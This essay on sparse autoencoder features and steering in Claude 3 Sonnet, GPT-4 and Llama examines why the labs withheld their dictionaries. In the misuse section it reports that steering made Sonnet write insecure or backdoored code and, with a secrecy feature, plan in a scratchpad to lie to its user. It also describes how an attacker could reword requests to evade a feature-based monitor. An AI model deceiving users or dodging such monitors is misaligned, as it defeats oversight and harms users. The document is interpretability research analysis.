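Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the Golden Gate demonstration on Sonnet. In 2025 a researcher in Paris tried the nearest alternative, making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with public weights, constantly bring up the Eiffel Tower. Neuronpedia hosted an open dictionary for the model, which had one clear Eiffel Tower feature, at layer 15 of 32. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

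Finding a workable strength was difficult. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 but produced repetitive nonsense at 11. When the researcher asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. Above 20, almost every answer was gibberish. Many of Anthropic's examples used five to ten times a feature's maximum, which here would have meant strengths of about 25 to 50.

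The researcher then tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for referring to the tower, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The best strength was about twice the feature's maximum, or roughly half the typical length of the model's vector at that layer. Ten times the maximum would therefore be about two and a half times the vector's length, so it is not surprising that the model broke down.

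It is less clear why Sonnet did not. Sonnet is a much larger model, and Anthropic may have picked a feature that happened to work well. The bridge feature's maximum may also be small compared with the length of Sonnet's vectors, in which case ten times the maximum is a smaller change than it sounds. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that their average squared length equals the model width. Anthropic has not published that width, so outsiders cannot make the comparison that was easy for Llama.

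For the main test, the researcher ran the steered model on 400 prompts and compared it with an unsteered Llama that had one extra instruction, to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response. Each answer's overall score was the harmonic mean of its three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

| Version of Llama | Fluency (0 to 2) | Overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
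| Steered with one feature | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Plain instruction, no steering | 1.55 | 1.67 |

The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 1.35 for following instructions. Neither average is very low, but many individual answers failed completely on at least one of the three criteria, which lowered the model's overall score.

Clamping the feature led to more mentions of the tower than adding a constant did, without lowering the other grades. Making the model's word choices less random and penalising repeated words improved its fluency. The researcher also tried steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once, since a single feature might capture only part of the concept, but this worked only slightly better than steering one.

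This experiment gives some idea of how much work it may take to steer a model that can still hold a conversation. The public saw one feature at one setting, and Anthropic has not said how many others it tried first. But the experiment covered only one concept in one small model, and the grades were noisy, so it does not show that the Golden Gate demonstration was a fluke.

### Could a user tell steering from a prompt?

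Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude through what it called a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The company stressed that it had not asked the model to play a role. It had not added a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message to tell a model how to behave, or fine-tuned the model, which would have changed its weights through further training.

A user could not have confirmed this from the conversation. Frequent mentions of the bridge don't prove it, because an instruction can produce them too, as the Llama comparison shows. The way the bridge came up is slightly better evidence. A model instructed to mention a landmark would normally give a working recipe and add a sentence about the landmark, but Willison's recipe listed bricks and seawater as ingredients. Still, a more elaborate prompt might have produced the same recipe, such as one telling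 the model that it *was* the bridge and saw everything in those terms.

Users could also have looked for answers in which the model contradicted itself. The Paris researcher noticed that a steered Llama could claim to be the Eiffel Tower and then take it back. Mowshowitz pointed to a similar case in Anthropic's paper, where Sonnet, with a feature for slurs turned up, alternated between using slurs and saying it was horrible to use them. This is roughly what one would expect if the clamp pushes the answer one way and the rest of the model, which is unchanged, pushes it back.

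Even a long record of such answers would not rule out fine-tuning. Someone could collect thousands of replies from a steered model and train an ordinary model to imitate them, including their contradictions. Asking the model would not help either, because its description of its own workings could be wrong, or it could have been instructed to deny having a prompt.

There is still good reason to believe Anthropic. It had published the method two days earlier, showing a similar result with the same feature, and it had little to gain by faking something it could already do. But that evidence comes from the paper, and the chat added almost nothing to it. Confirming the change directly would have required access to the model's vectors before and after it.

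The description of the change as "surgical" is more doubtful than the denial that a system prompt was used. The word is accurate for the edit itself, which changes the vector along one direction at one layer, but it overstates how precise the results are. In Anthropic's own tests five months later, a feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration more than a feature about immigrants did.

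## GPT-4: a feature viewer beside open dictionaries for GPT-2

On 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published a similar study of two of its own models. It released dictionaries and the code to run them for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose weights anyone can download, but only a website for browsing features for GPT-4. In the paper's abstract, Gao and colleagues describe the release as "code and autoencoders for open-source models, as well as a visualizer".

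The study came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was breaking up at the time. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, are among the paper's nine authors. Fortune (2024) reported that both had announced in mid-May that they were leaving. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting it up and merging it into other teams. The paper thanks David Farhi for supporting the work after the two leaders left. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement links the departures to what OpenAI chose to release.

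### Dictionaries that anyone could download

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a residual stream with 768 entries. OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), the page that accompanies the code, lists dictionaries for five places in each layer, or 60 places in all. Each layer has two steps, attention, which moves information between tokens, and then the neurons. Two of the five places are the residual stream after each step, two are the vectors that the steps add to the stream, and the last is the neurons' activations.

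Neuronpedia's *2-MLP_32K-OAI* (2024) describes a GPT-2 small dictionary with 32,768 features, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* (2024) describes one with 131,072. Because the model's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, the larger dictionary has about 200 million encoder and decoder weights, more than the model's own total of about 124 million.

OpenAI also provided a short example program. It runs GPT-2 on the words "This is an example of a prompt that", records the vectors at one layer, passes them through the encoder and decoder, and prints the reconstruction error. A researcher only had to replace the prompt to see how the features responded to a different text. The code has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and includes the programs for training dictionaries and displaying their features.

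Other people soon made the dictionaries easier to use, without needing further help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* offers some of them in a format that SAELens can load with a few lines of code, and Neuronpedia displays them on its searchable feature pages for GPT-2.

### The dictionary for GPT-4

OpenAI trained its largest GPT-4 dictionary, with 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens. It recorded the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network, later than the halfway point Anthropic had used. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end, where they expected many features, but before the layers that specialise in predicting the next token.

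Only 7% of the features were dead, which leaves about 15 million live ones. Anthropic's largest dictionary had twice as many features but only 11.7 million live ones. OpenAI credits two changes to the training. Each feature's encoder direction starts out the same as its decoder direction, and an extra penalty trains the dead features. At each step, the autoencoder takes the dead features that come closest to firing, typically 512, and uses them to predict the part of the vector that the live features missed. The penalty is the squared error of this prediction, which is added to the main error, usually with a weight of 1/32. In tests on GPT-2 without these changes, up to 90% of features died.

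OpenAI did not have enough compute to train the dictionary until its error stopped falling. OpenAI also used texts of only 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, in all its experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours to appear. For example, no training text could have contained a whole contract whose last page contradicts its first.

### Why one measure gives 98.2% and another gives 10%

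To test how much of GPT-4's residual stream the dictionary captured, OpenAI replaced the stream with the dictionary's reconstruction and ran the later layers on that. OpenAI left out the reconstruction error, which Anthropic adds back when steering. It then measured GPT-4's loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions.

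Earlier studies had compared this loss with the loss after setting the vectors to zero:

share recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_model)

The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2% by this measure, but L_zero is an extremely high baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero five sixths of the way through the network removes everything the earlier layers computed, including the identity of the current token, so almost any reconstruction gives a much lower loss.

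Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-4's loss is 2 normally, 12 with a zeroed stream, and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The share recovered is 9.82 / 10, or 98.2%. A much worse reconstruction, with a loss of 3, would still recover 90%, even though raising the loss from 2 to 3 is like going from choosing among about seven equally likely tokens each time to choosing among about 20.

Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to estimate how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction. It would need 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The two results are compatible because a model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows. In the invented example, if ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 8%, a model with a loss of 2.18 used about a tenth of the training compute of a model with a loss of 2.

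The second measure gives a much better idea of how far the dictionary is from complete. But compute and concepts are not proportional, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that the dictionary contains 10% of GPT-4's concepts. A single average also doesn't show which abilities suffer most. The score might be lower for longer texts. In tests on GPT-2, OpenAI found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present there.

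Outsiders could not check either number for GPT-4. Checking them requires the dictionary and the model, and the second also requires knowing the loss that models like GPT-4 reach with less compute. OpenAI had a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup.

### What the viewer showed

On the day of the release, Willison wrote in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that the viewer had a homepage of interesting features and an "I'm feeling lucky" button that opened a random one. He also copied a note from the site: "Only 65536 features available." According to the note, the example texts came from a version of The Pile without certain copyrighted parts, not from OpenAI's internal training data.

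The note almost certainly refers to the GPT-4 dictionary, and 65,536 features are about 0.4% of it. The paper and the announcement describe the viewer as covering the 16-million-feature dictionary and don't mention this limit, so a reader could easily have assumed that the viewer included all the features.

A random sample of 65,536 features is large enough to show what typical features look like. OpenAI does not appear to have explained how it chose the features in its sample. If it took the first 65,536 by number, the sample should be close to random, because each feature starts training in a random direction. But the sample is poor for finding a particular concept. If the dictionary had exactly one feature for a given landmark or chemical, the chance that the viewer includes it would be about one in 250.

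OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), shows one GPT-4 feature labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". Four of its five example texts fit this label well, including one about software with warts and one about churches that have become warped. The fifth praises a lifelike 3-D image for its perfection. Perhaps the feature responds to any discussion of whether something is perfect, in which case the label is too narrow. Running a few sentences of plain praise through the encoder would help settle this, but only OpenAI could do it.

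The Decoder reported that other features in the release related to price increases, model training logs, and algebraic rings, a type of mathematical structure. Willison picked out a stranger one, feature 5140, which covered texts about God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and passing information to the Admiralty. These texts might all be about answering to an authority, or they might have nothing in common.

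A later 2025 version of the paper prints example texts for six features, three of which Gao and colleagues describe as cherry-picked and three as random. For each feature, they give five of the texts that activate it most strongly and five random texts that activate it. One of the cherry-picked features responds to ratification in English, Danish and French. Another is for adenosine and dopamine receptors, but its random texts include one about a receptor for acetylcholine, a different chemical.

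The three random features have no labels. One seems to be about academies. Another fires on texts that nearly all use "by" to explain how something happens, as in "connected by the conduit", and the third fires mostly on computer code. The captions do not name the model. All six feature numbers are below 65,536, which would fit the GPT-4 viewer, but several of the GPT-2 dictionaries also include some or all of these numbers.

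The two models differ most in the evidence about how features affect output. In GPT-2, OpenAI set features to zero one at a time and measured how its predictions changed over 16 tokens. The effect of a typical feature was concentrated on the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the possible predictions, compared with 60% for an ordinary entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues write that these effects often made sense and refer readers to the viewer for examples. The paper reports no such test for individual GPT-4 features.

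OpenAI also looked for safety-relevant features in a GPT-2 dictionary with 131,072 features. As Anthropic had done with Sonnet, the team searched for the features that most favoured particular next tokens, and it quickly found some for profanity and for child sexual content. Clamping the profanity feature to negative values made GPT-2 swear much less, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. The paper has no warning about offensive content like the one in Anthropic's appendix, and names no safety-related feature of GPT-4.

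| | GPT-4 | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Features open to inspection | 65,536 of 16 million | All features in the released dictionaries |
| Texts | Passages from The Pile, as shown in the viewer | Any text |
| Output effects reported in the paper | Only for the whole reconstruction | For individual features |
| Running new text through the encoder | Only OpenAI | Anyone |
| Clamping a feature | Only OpenAI | Anyone |

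### OpenAI's doubts about its own features

In its announcement, OpenAI warned that many features were still hard to interpret. Some fired with no clear pattern, and others fired on texts unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. OpenAI added that it did not "have good ways to check the validity of interpretations".

Gao and colleagues found that most features in their GPT-2 dictionaries seemed interpretable even on random activations. In GPT-4 they found more complex features, but a large fraction of the random activations did not fit a single concept. Outsiders could therefore thoroughly test the GPT-2 features, which OpenAI considered fairly clean, but had to rely on the viewer for the more doubtful GPT-4 features.

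OpenAI ran one systematic test on the GPT-4 features, using 61 sets of labelled texts. Each set had a yes-or-no question, such as whether a news story was about sport or whether a person was alive. For each question, OpenAI looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. This comes closer to testing recall than a feature page does.

The GPT-4 dictionaries did better on this test than individual entries of the residual stream, and they improved during training even though the autoencoders never saw the labels. In the largest dictionary, features useful for the test began to develop after about 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the dictionaries contain some recognisable concepts. But Gao and colleagues say the test is quite noisy and depends on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should have. The 61 questions also cover very little of what 16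 million features might represent.

The features also came from only one layer. OpenAI pointed out that finding them doesn't explain how GPT-4 computes them or how later layers use them. It thought fully mapping a model like GPT-4 might take billions or trillions of features. In the short term, it hoped to use the features it had already found to monitor and steer its models, and said it planned to test this.

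### What other researchers could take from the GPT-4 work

The GPT-4 experiments were also useful to people who would never have access to GPT-4, because OpenAI published the training method in detail. Besides the TopK rule and the measures against dead features, the paper describes how to split a very large autoencoder across many processors and skip most multiplications by zero. OpenAI also released the training code. Other researchers have since used a modified TopK rule to train 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and published them for download.

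OpenAI also published formulas for predicting how good a dictionary will be before training it. For GPT-4, it fitted this one:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

Here n is the number of features, k is the number active on each token, and L is the reconstruction error after full training. Always guessing the average vector would give an error of 1. For a dictionary with 65,536 features, the formula gives an error of 0.45 when 32 are active and 0.36 when 128 are. With 128 active, doubling the number of features lowers the error only to 0.34. The second term of the formula does not contain n, so adding features cannot reduce that part of the error, which is 0.18 when 128 features are active. Gao and colleagues did not expect this limit and do not fully understand it. They suspect that some of the vectors' content is close to random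 noise.

Larger dictionaries also take more tokens to train. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so doubling the features takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about twice as much compute, because the encoder compares the token's vector with every feature. Total training compute therefore roughly triples.

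A researcher working on another model could not reuse these numbers directly, because OpenAI found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k. But the general form of the formulas could save a lot of trial and error, as could the rule that the highest workable learning rate (the size of each training step) falls with the square root of n. Both were especially helpful to other AI companies, which had large models of their own.

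Outsiders can learn little about GPT-4 itself from the formulas. One of them, in the 2025 version by Gao and colleagues, gives the lowest error that OpenAI could reach with a given amount of compute as 0.09 + 0.056 C^−0.084, where C is that amount as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. The error is 0.31 when C is one ten-millionth and 0.24 when C is a hundred times larger. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute either result would take.

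## Why the labs showed features and kept the dictionaries

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have explained why it kept its dictionaries private, though both gave general reasons for withholding details of their models. Readers have to infer any more specific reason from those statements and from what each company chose to publish.

### What Anthropic said

Anthropic comes closest to explaining why it withheld the dictionaries in the Sonnet paper, where Templeton and colleagues call the model proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". The dictionaries would fit on their list of omissions but don't appear there. The list may be incomplete, since they introduce it with "such as".

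For more on safety and publishing, the team refers readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the company's strategy that describes how it thinks about publishing. The statement dates from March 2023, seven months before Anthropic's first paper on dictionaries, and does not mention them.

Anthropic divides its research into three areas. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, and includes work that makes language models more efficient. Anthropic generally does not publish this research, because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science checks whether such training works and whether a model's behaviour will stay safe. In this third area Anthropic includes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt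 to reverse engineer a network into algorithms that people can understand.

Anthropic sets no explicit publishing rule for the two alignment areas, but it says it has released "a steady stream of safety-oriented research". Under this scheme, it would publish a paper about Sonnet's features but withhold Sonnet's width and depth. A dictionary for Sonnet is both an interpretability result and a partial description of a commercial model, so the strategy could support either releasing or withholding it.

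Some of Anthropic's aims support disclosure. It hopes interpretability will reveal whether a model is only "playing along" with safety tests, and it wants to be able to warn others about unsafe models. They would have more reason to believe a warning if they could repeat the measurements behind it. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that API access is not enough for interpretability research on large models. It uses this to explain why a safety company needs to build its own models, but the same limit applies to outside researchers who want to study Claude.

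In the Sonnet paper, "safety" could refer to preventing misuse of Sonnet's features or to avoiding faster progress in capabilities, which is the danger Anthropic connects with publishing in the strategy document. On the second reading, keeping Sonnet's size secret is a safety measure because it makes a similar model harder to build. It also protects Anthropic's business. Either motive would explain the same omissions, so outsiders cannot tell from them which one mattered more.

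In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's strategy document, Matuschak objects that the company never discusses anyone's incentives. Matuschak expects founders, funders, employees and the company itself all to face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". The note criticizes Anthropic's strategy as a whole and does not mention dictionaries, but a reader who agrees with it will probably give more weight to the "competitive" reasons for withholding them than to the "safety" reasons.

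### What OpenAI said

In its June 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was sharing its paper, code and feature viewer "to foster further exploration". It did not explain why it was withholding the GPT-4 dictionary, and Gao and colleagues do not appear to either.

OpenAI had given its general reasons 15 months earlier. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Anthropic later gave the same two reasons for Sonnet. Neither company said which reason mattered more, or how knowing a model's size could help someone do harm.

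OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". A company could similarly let chosen researchers use a dictionary on its own machines under a confidentiality agreement. Most possible objections to a public download are much weaker against this arrangement. Anthropic's steering API offered some access of this kind, but neither company appears to have announced it for a whole dictionary.

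### A dictionary would reveal the model's width

The remaining possible reasons are inferences. The first is that the labs may have wanted to keep the model's architecture secret. The decoder weights form a table with one column for each feature and one row for each dimension of the residual stream, so anyone who downloaded the table could count the rows and learn the model's width.

The simplest disguises would not work. Rotating all the feature directions together changes the numbers but not the number of rows. Adding rows of zeros makes the model look wider, but it leaves the table's rank unchanged. The rank is the number of independent directions among the columns, meaning directions that nobody can build by combining the others. A dictionary with millions of features almost certainly has enough independent directions to fill the residual stream, so its rank equals the width. Standard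 software can calculate the rank from a sample of the features. (OpenAI subtracted each vector's mean before training, which might lower the effective rank by one.)

The three-feature dictionary from the first section shows why. Its directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Adding a zero to each gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0). A rotation can then hide the zeros:

- Feature 1: (0.8, 0, 0.6)
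- Feature 2: (0, 1, 0)
- Feature 3: (−0.48, −0.8, −0.36)

The model's true width is 2, although this looks like a dictionary for a model of width 3. The third direction is still −0.6 times the first plus −0.8 times the second, so only two directions are independent.

A table of cosine similarities between all the features would also reveal the model's width, because the table has the same rank as the decoder. Anthropic's two-dimensional maps do not reveal the width.

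A lab that wants to hide its model's width has a reason to withhold the exact decoder weights, but it could still safely release some information about them. It could replace each direction with 4,000 random weighted sums of its entries, a technique called random projection. The cosine similarity between two directions would typically change by only about 0.016, and the rank would reveal only that the model's width was at least 4,000. Researchers could use the projected directions to find a feature's close neighbours, but not to steer a model.

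Width matters because it helps determine a model's size. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × (number of layers) × (width)² parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion, close to the official figure of 175 billion. Outsiders' guesses for Sonnet's width range from 8,200 to 30,000. With the same number of layers, a model at the upper end would have about 13 times as many parameters as one at the lower end. Knowing the width would therefore rule out many possible sizes, but estimating the size would also require the number of layers.

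People try to estimate undisclosed numbers, such as a model's size, from what a lab publishes. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticises OpenAI's report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand GPT-4's architecture, then estimates from a scaling plot in the report that the model has on the order of 17 trillion parameters. The estimate relies on a scaling law from 2020 and assumes that prediction losses on code and ordinary language are comparable, so it is unreliable. But attempts like this still give a lab a reason to leave units off its plots.

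Both labs also withheld much smaller clues about their models. Gao and colleagues write that they used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 they give the layer's position only as a fraction of the depth. Templeton and colleagues say only that they used the middle layer, and they write the model's width as D without giving its value. Publishing the decoder weights would have revealed that value, because each feature's decoder vector has D entries.

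Researchers showed in 2024 that outsiders could infer the width of some closed models through the models' APIs. If a competitor can already find the width, withholding the dictionary protects less. However, a company can change its API after such a discovery but cannot recall a file that people have downloaded.

Secrecy about width also does not explain why neither company offered a query service. Such a service would return only feature activations, so it would reveal far less about the architecture than the dictionaries would.

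### Misuse would require access to the model

Anthropic had evidence that steering can be dangerous. Templeton and colleagues write that it can be used "to circumvent model safeguards", and the scam email is one of several examples. When they clamped a feature for unsafe code to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a common kind of security flaw. Turning up a feature for backdoors led it to write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input there. When they turned up a feature for secrecy, Sonnet reasoned in a scratchpad before answering and planned there to lie to the user.

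Clamping a feature requires changing the model's activations while it runs, so nobody could do it with the dictionary alone. Outsiders could only send text to Sonnet and read its replies, unless Anthropic gave them a steering tool or the weights leaked.

A public dictionary would make a leak of Sonnet's weights somewhat worse, but the leak itself would do most of the damage. Templeton and colleagues say dictionary learning has to be done only once, after which finding a useful direction usually takes only one or a few prompts. A thief with the weights could skip that work by downloading the dictionary. Without it, the thief could still fine-tune the model to undo its safety training, or find some steering directions by comparing texts with and without a concept, as Anthropic had done.

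Anthropic's publications also suggest that misuse of the dictionary was not its main concern. The appendix to the Sonnet paper gives labels and ID numbers for features about nerve agents, homemade explosives and modifying viruses to spread more easily. If the dictionary and the model both leaked, someone could use this list to find these features. A company that was very worried about this could have published fewer labels or left out the numbers. Anthropic refused to link to only one page, which contained unpleasant texts, so that decision protected readers and did little to prevent misuse.

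Misuse is a stronger argument against a public steering service. Such a service lets users change the model's internal activations, which they otherwise can't do. This is presumably why Anthropic required applicants for its steering API to agree not to bypass Claude's safety training.

Even a service that only reported activations could help attackers avoid detection if the company used the same features to monitor its models. Both companies were interested in this use. OpenAI planned to test features for monitoring its most advanced models, and Templeton and colleagues hoped that features could help detect and stop requests such as help with biological weapons. An attacker could reword a dangerous request until the monitored feature no longer activated, then send that wording to the real product. This is a sensible reason to keep an encoder private, but neither company appears to have given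 it.

### The example texts already protected the training data

Both companies also kept their training data secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* omits details of dataset construction. A feature page consists mostly of passages of text, so it could easily have exposed private training data. Both labs avoided this by using passages from public datasets.

The dictionary gives some indication of what was in its training data, even though it contains no passages from it. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, a concept usually has to appear about once in 12 million tokens to get its own feature. The appendix lists a feature for Universal Paperclips, a computer game about making paperclips, which suggests that the training text mentioned the game, or things closely related to it, at roughly that rate or more often.

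This is only weak evidence about Sonnet. Some rarer concepts have features by chance. The dictionary and the model were also trained on very similar texts, and Templeton and colleagues do not know how much the pattern depends on each text.

Readers get this clue from the published label. The decoder weights alone are unlabeled numbers, and nobody could tell from them which column represents the paperclip game. The feature pages therefore reveal more about the training data than the dictionary would. Concern about revealing training data explains why the labs chose public texts for their examples, but not why they withheld the weights.

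### Outsiders could have studied the decoder weights

The companies may also have thought that a dictionary would be of little use to people who could not run the model. This is correct for reading new texts, and it would explain why OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2 but not for GPT-4.

But some research needs only the decoder weights. Templeton and colleagues concluded from their maps that distance between directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". The pattern was less tidy around a feature for inner conflict than around the bridge and immunology features. Features about trade-offs were in a different region from features about guilt and reluctance, but the neighbourhood did not divide into clear clusters.

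Outsiders could have used the decoder weights and the published labels to test this claim on a much larger set of features. They could also have measured the distances directly instead of relying on a flat map that distorts some of them. They could presumably have used the feature IDs to match each decoder column to its label.

Outsiders could also have compared Anthropic's three dictionaries, for example by counting how many features in the smallest have a close match in the largest. Comparing Sonnet with a different model is harder because a direction in one model's space has no set meaning in the other's. But rotating a model's residual stream does not change the angles between features, so a researcher could have checked whether pairs of concepts that are close together in Sonnet are also close together in GPT-2.

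Even if the weights had been useless, that would have been a reason not to publish them only if publishing also had some drawback or risk.

### Cost, quality and reputation

The cost of hosting the files was probably minor. File size might explain why Anthropic did not publish its largest dictionary, but not why it withheld all three. If Sonnet's width is 8,200, the largest dictionary would be roughly a terabyte, which is inconvenient to download, but the smallest would be only about 34 gigabytes, less than many video games.

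A query service would have been more expensive because the encoder multiplies the model's vector by every feature's weights. At a width of 8,200, this takes about 275 billion multiplications per token for the largest dictionary and 8.6 billion for the smallest. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 100 billion multiplications per token, so the largest encoder could cost more to run than the model itself, while the smallest would add less than a tenth to the cost. Anthropic also ran Golden Gate Claude for the public for a day, so some extra cost was acceptable.

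Staff time is harder to estimate. A public release needs documentation and someone to answer questions, and OpenAI's team was breaking up at the time. This could have mattered, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Both labs also had reasons to see their dictionaries as unfinished. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. They also believed their sparsity penalty made the encoder consistently underestimate activations, which significantly harmed the dictionaries. Gao and colleagues thought larger dictionaries and better methods might fix the many GPT-4 features that did not fit a single concept. Either team might have preferred to wait for a better version.

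A wish to hide these problems is a less likely motive, since both teams described them in their papers. OpenAI even preferred the less flattering of its two measures of the GPT-4 dictionary. Still, critics would have needed the dictionaries to count the flaws themselves.

Release also risked embarrassment, because anyone with the dictionary and a way to interpret it could look for features about a politician or a religion and present them as Claude's opinions. Templeton and colleagues warn against such conclusions, noting that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things.

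Yet the team published some results that were easy to misread. They asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and excluded the features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. The team also printed part of the reply in which a steered Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and self-criticism, even though they found the reply unnerving.

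So Anthropic accepted some embarrassment, at least when it could choose the examples and explain them. It put effort into the explanation, and the paper thanks the communications team for its support and the policy team for helping to write a two-page summary of the policy implications. A public dictionary would have let other people choose the examples. That could have been a reason to withhold it, but the evidence is only circumstantial.

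### Why the labs published features at all

Both companies published something about their models' features partly because they needed evidence for their claims, though publishing nothing would have been the safest way to protect the models. Anthropic's 2023 dictionaries were for a model with a single layer, and Templeton and colleagues write that a major concern then was whether the method would work on state-of-the-art models. Results from another small model could not have answered that question.

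Training scores would not have been enough either, because a dictionary can score well without being understandable. The papers had to show example texts that some features fire on, so that readers could judge for themselves. They could convince readers without releasing the dictionaries, because readers were used to closed models and did not expect to repeat every measurement.

Both labs also said they wanted to help other researchers. OpenAI hoped its paper would make large autoencoders easier to train, and it released code and GPT-2 dictionaries that served this purpose directly. Templeton and colleagues hoped their safety-related features would "encourage future work" to find out whether such features are useful.

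Anthropic's release was less suited to that goal. The paper ends with questions for further study, including which features fire during a jailbreak, which ones must stay inactive for Claude to refuse to help with chemical or biological weapons, and whether features could show that fine-tuning has made bad behaviour more likely. Answering these questions for Claude requires running new texts through the model and the encoder. Other researchers could study the same questions in open models, but they needed Anthropic's help to study them in Claude.

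Publicity is the other likely reason. A journalist or a member of a legislature can understand a page of coloured examples, but can do nothing with a file of decoder weights. Golden Gate Claude was meant for the public too, and Anthropic's strategy document gives the company's motto as "show, don't tell". Feature pages brought most of the public attention that a full release could have, without revealing the model's width.

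### Which reasons have the best evidence

Secrecy about the models' architecture is the best-supported reason for withholding the dictionaries. Both companies had a stated policy of keeping this information private, and releasing a dictionary would have broken it. Both teams also avoided giving even small clues about width and depth. This explanation is still an inference, because neither company has said that it kept the dictionary for this reason. It could be tested if the width of a closed model became public. The explanation would be much stronger if the company then released that model's dictionary, but if it still refused, some other reason would have to be important too.

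The next explanation is that a dictionary has limited use without its model. This is mostly true, and it fits OpenAI's decision to publish dictionaries only for GPT-2. But secrecy would have led to the same decision, so the GPT-2 release isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Limited usefulness probably made secrecy easier to choose, because few people could have used the withheld dictionaries anyway.

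Misuse ranks third among the reasons for withholding the dictionaries. Both companies mentioned safety, and Anthropic showed that steering can defeat a model's safeguards. But someone would need leaked model weights to misuse a public dictionary, and Anthropic published the ID numbers of many dangerous features. Misuse would rank first among the reasons not to offer a public query or steering service, because secrecy about the architecture is a much weaker objection to such a service.

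There is little direct evidence that the labs withheld the dictionaries because of reputation, quality or cost. Reputation is the most plausible of the three, because Anthropic took such care over presentation that it may have wanted to control which features people saw. Doubts about quality are less plausible, because both labs published criticisms of their own work, and hosting costs cannot explain why Anthropic withheld its smallest dictionary. Protecting training data is the weakest reason, because both labs had already addressed that concern by choosing public example texts.

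## What outsiders could check from the published pages

Someone with only the feature pages could dispute a label and estimate a feature's precision on the kind of text shown. They could not test the feature on new text without the model and the encoder. The table shows whether the pages were enough for nine things a researcher might want to do with the features of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4.

| Operation | Possible from the pages? | What is missing |
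|---|---|---|
| Read examples and dispute a label | Yes | Nothing |
| Estimate precision | Only on the kind of text shown | Model and encoder, for any other text |
| Compare similar features from the two labs | Only by subject | Both models and both encoders |
| Run a feature on new text | No | Model and encoder |
| Measure recall | No | Model and encoder |
| Test prompts in chat format | No | Model and encoder |
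| Set a feature to zero, or steer with it | No | Model, and the feature's encoder and decoder weights |
| Trace a circuit of features across layers | No | Model, and dictionaries for several layers |
| Train a second dictionary and compare | No | Model for the training, first dictionary for the comparison |

### Arguing with the labels

Two days after Anthropic's paper came out, *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) used the examples given for several of Sonnet's features to question them. The Rwanda feature did not seem to fire on the word "Rwanda" at all. The Margaret Thatcher feature fired strongly on some parts of her name and weakly on others, while the Lincoln feature worked well however his name was split. The Los Angeles feature fired more strongly on the tokens after the city's area codes than on the codes themselves.

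These doubts are reasonable, but outsiders cannot settle them from the published pages. A model may keep track of a concept after the word that introduced it, so a Los Angeles feature could well stay active through the rest of a phone number. Anthropic's simplified tokenizer may also have moved some of the colouring. Running a dozen new sentences about Rwanda would help show which explanation is right, but only Anthropic could do that.

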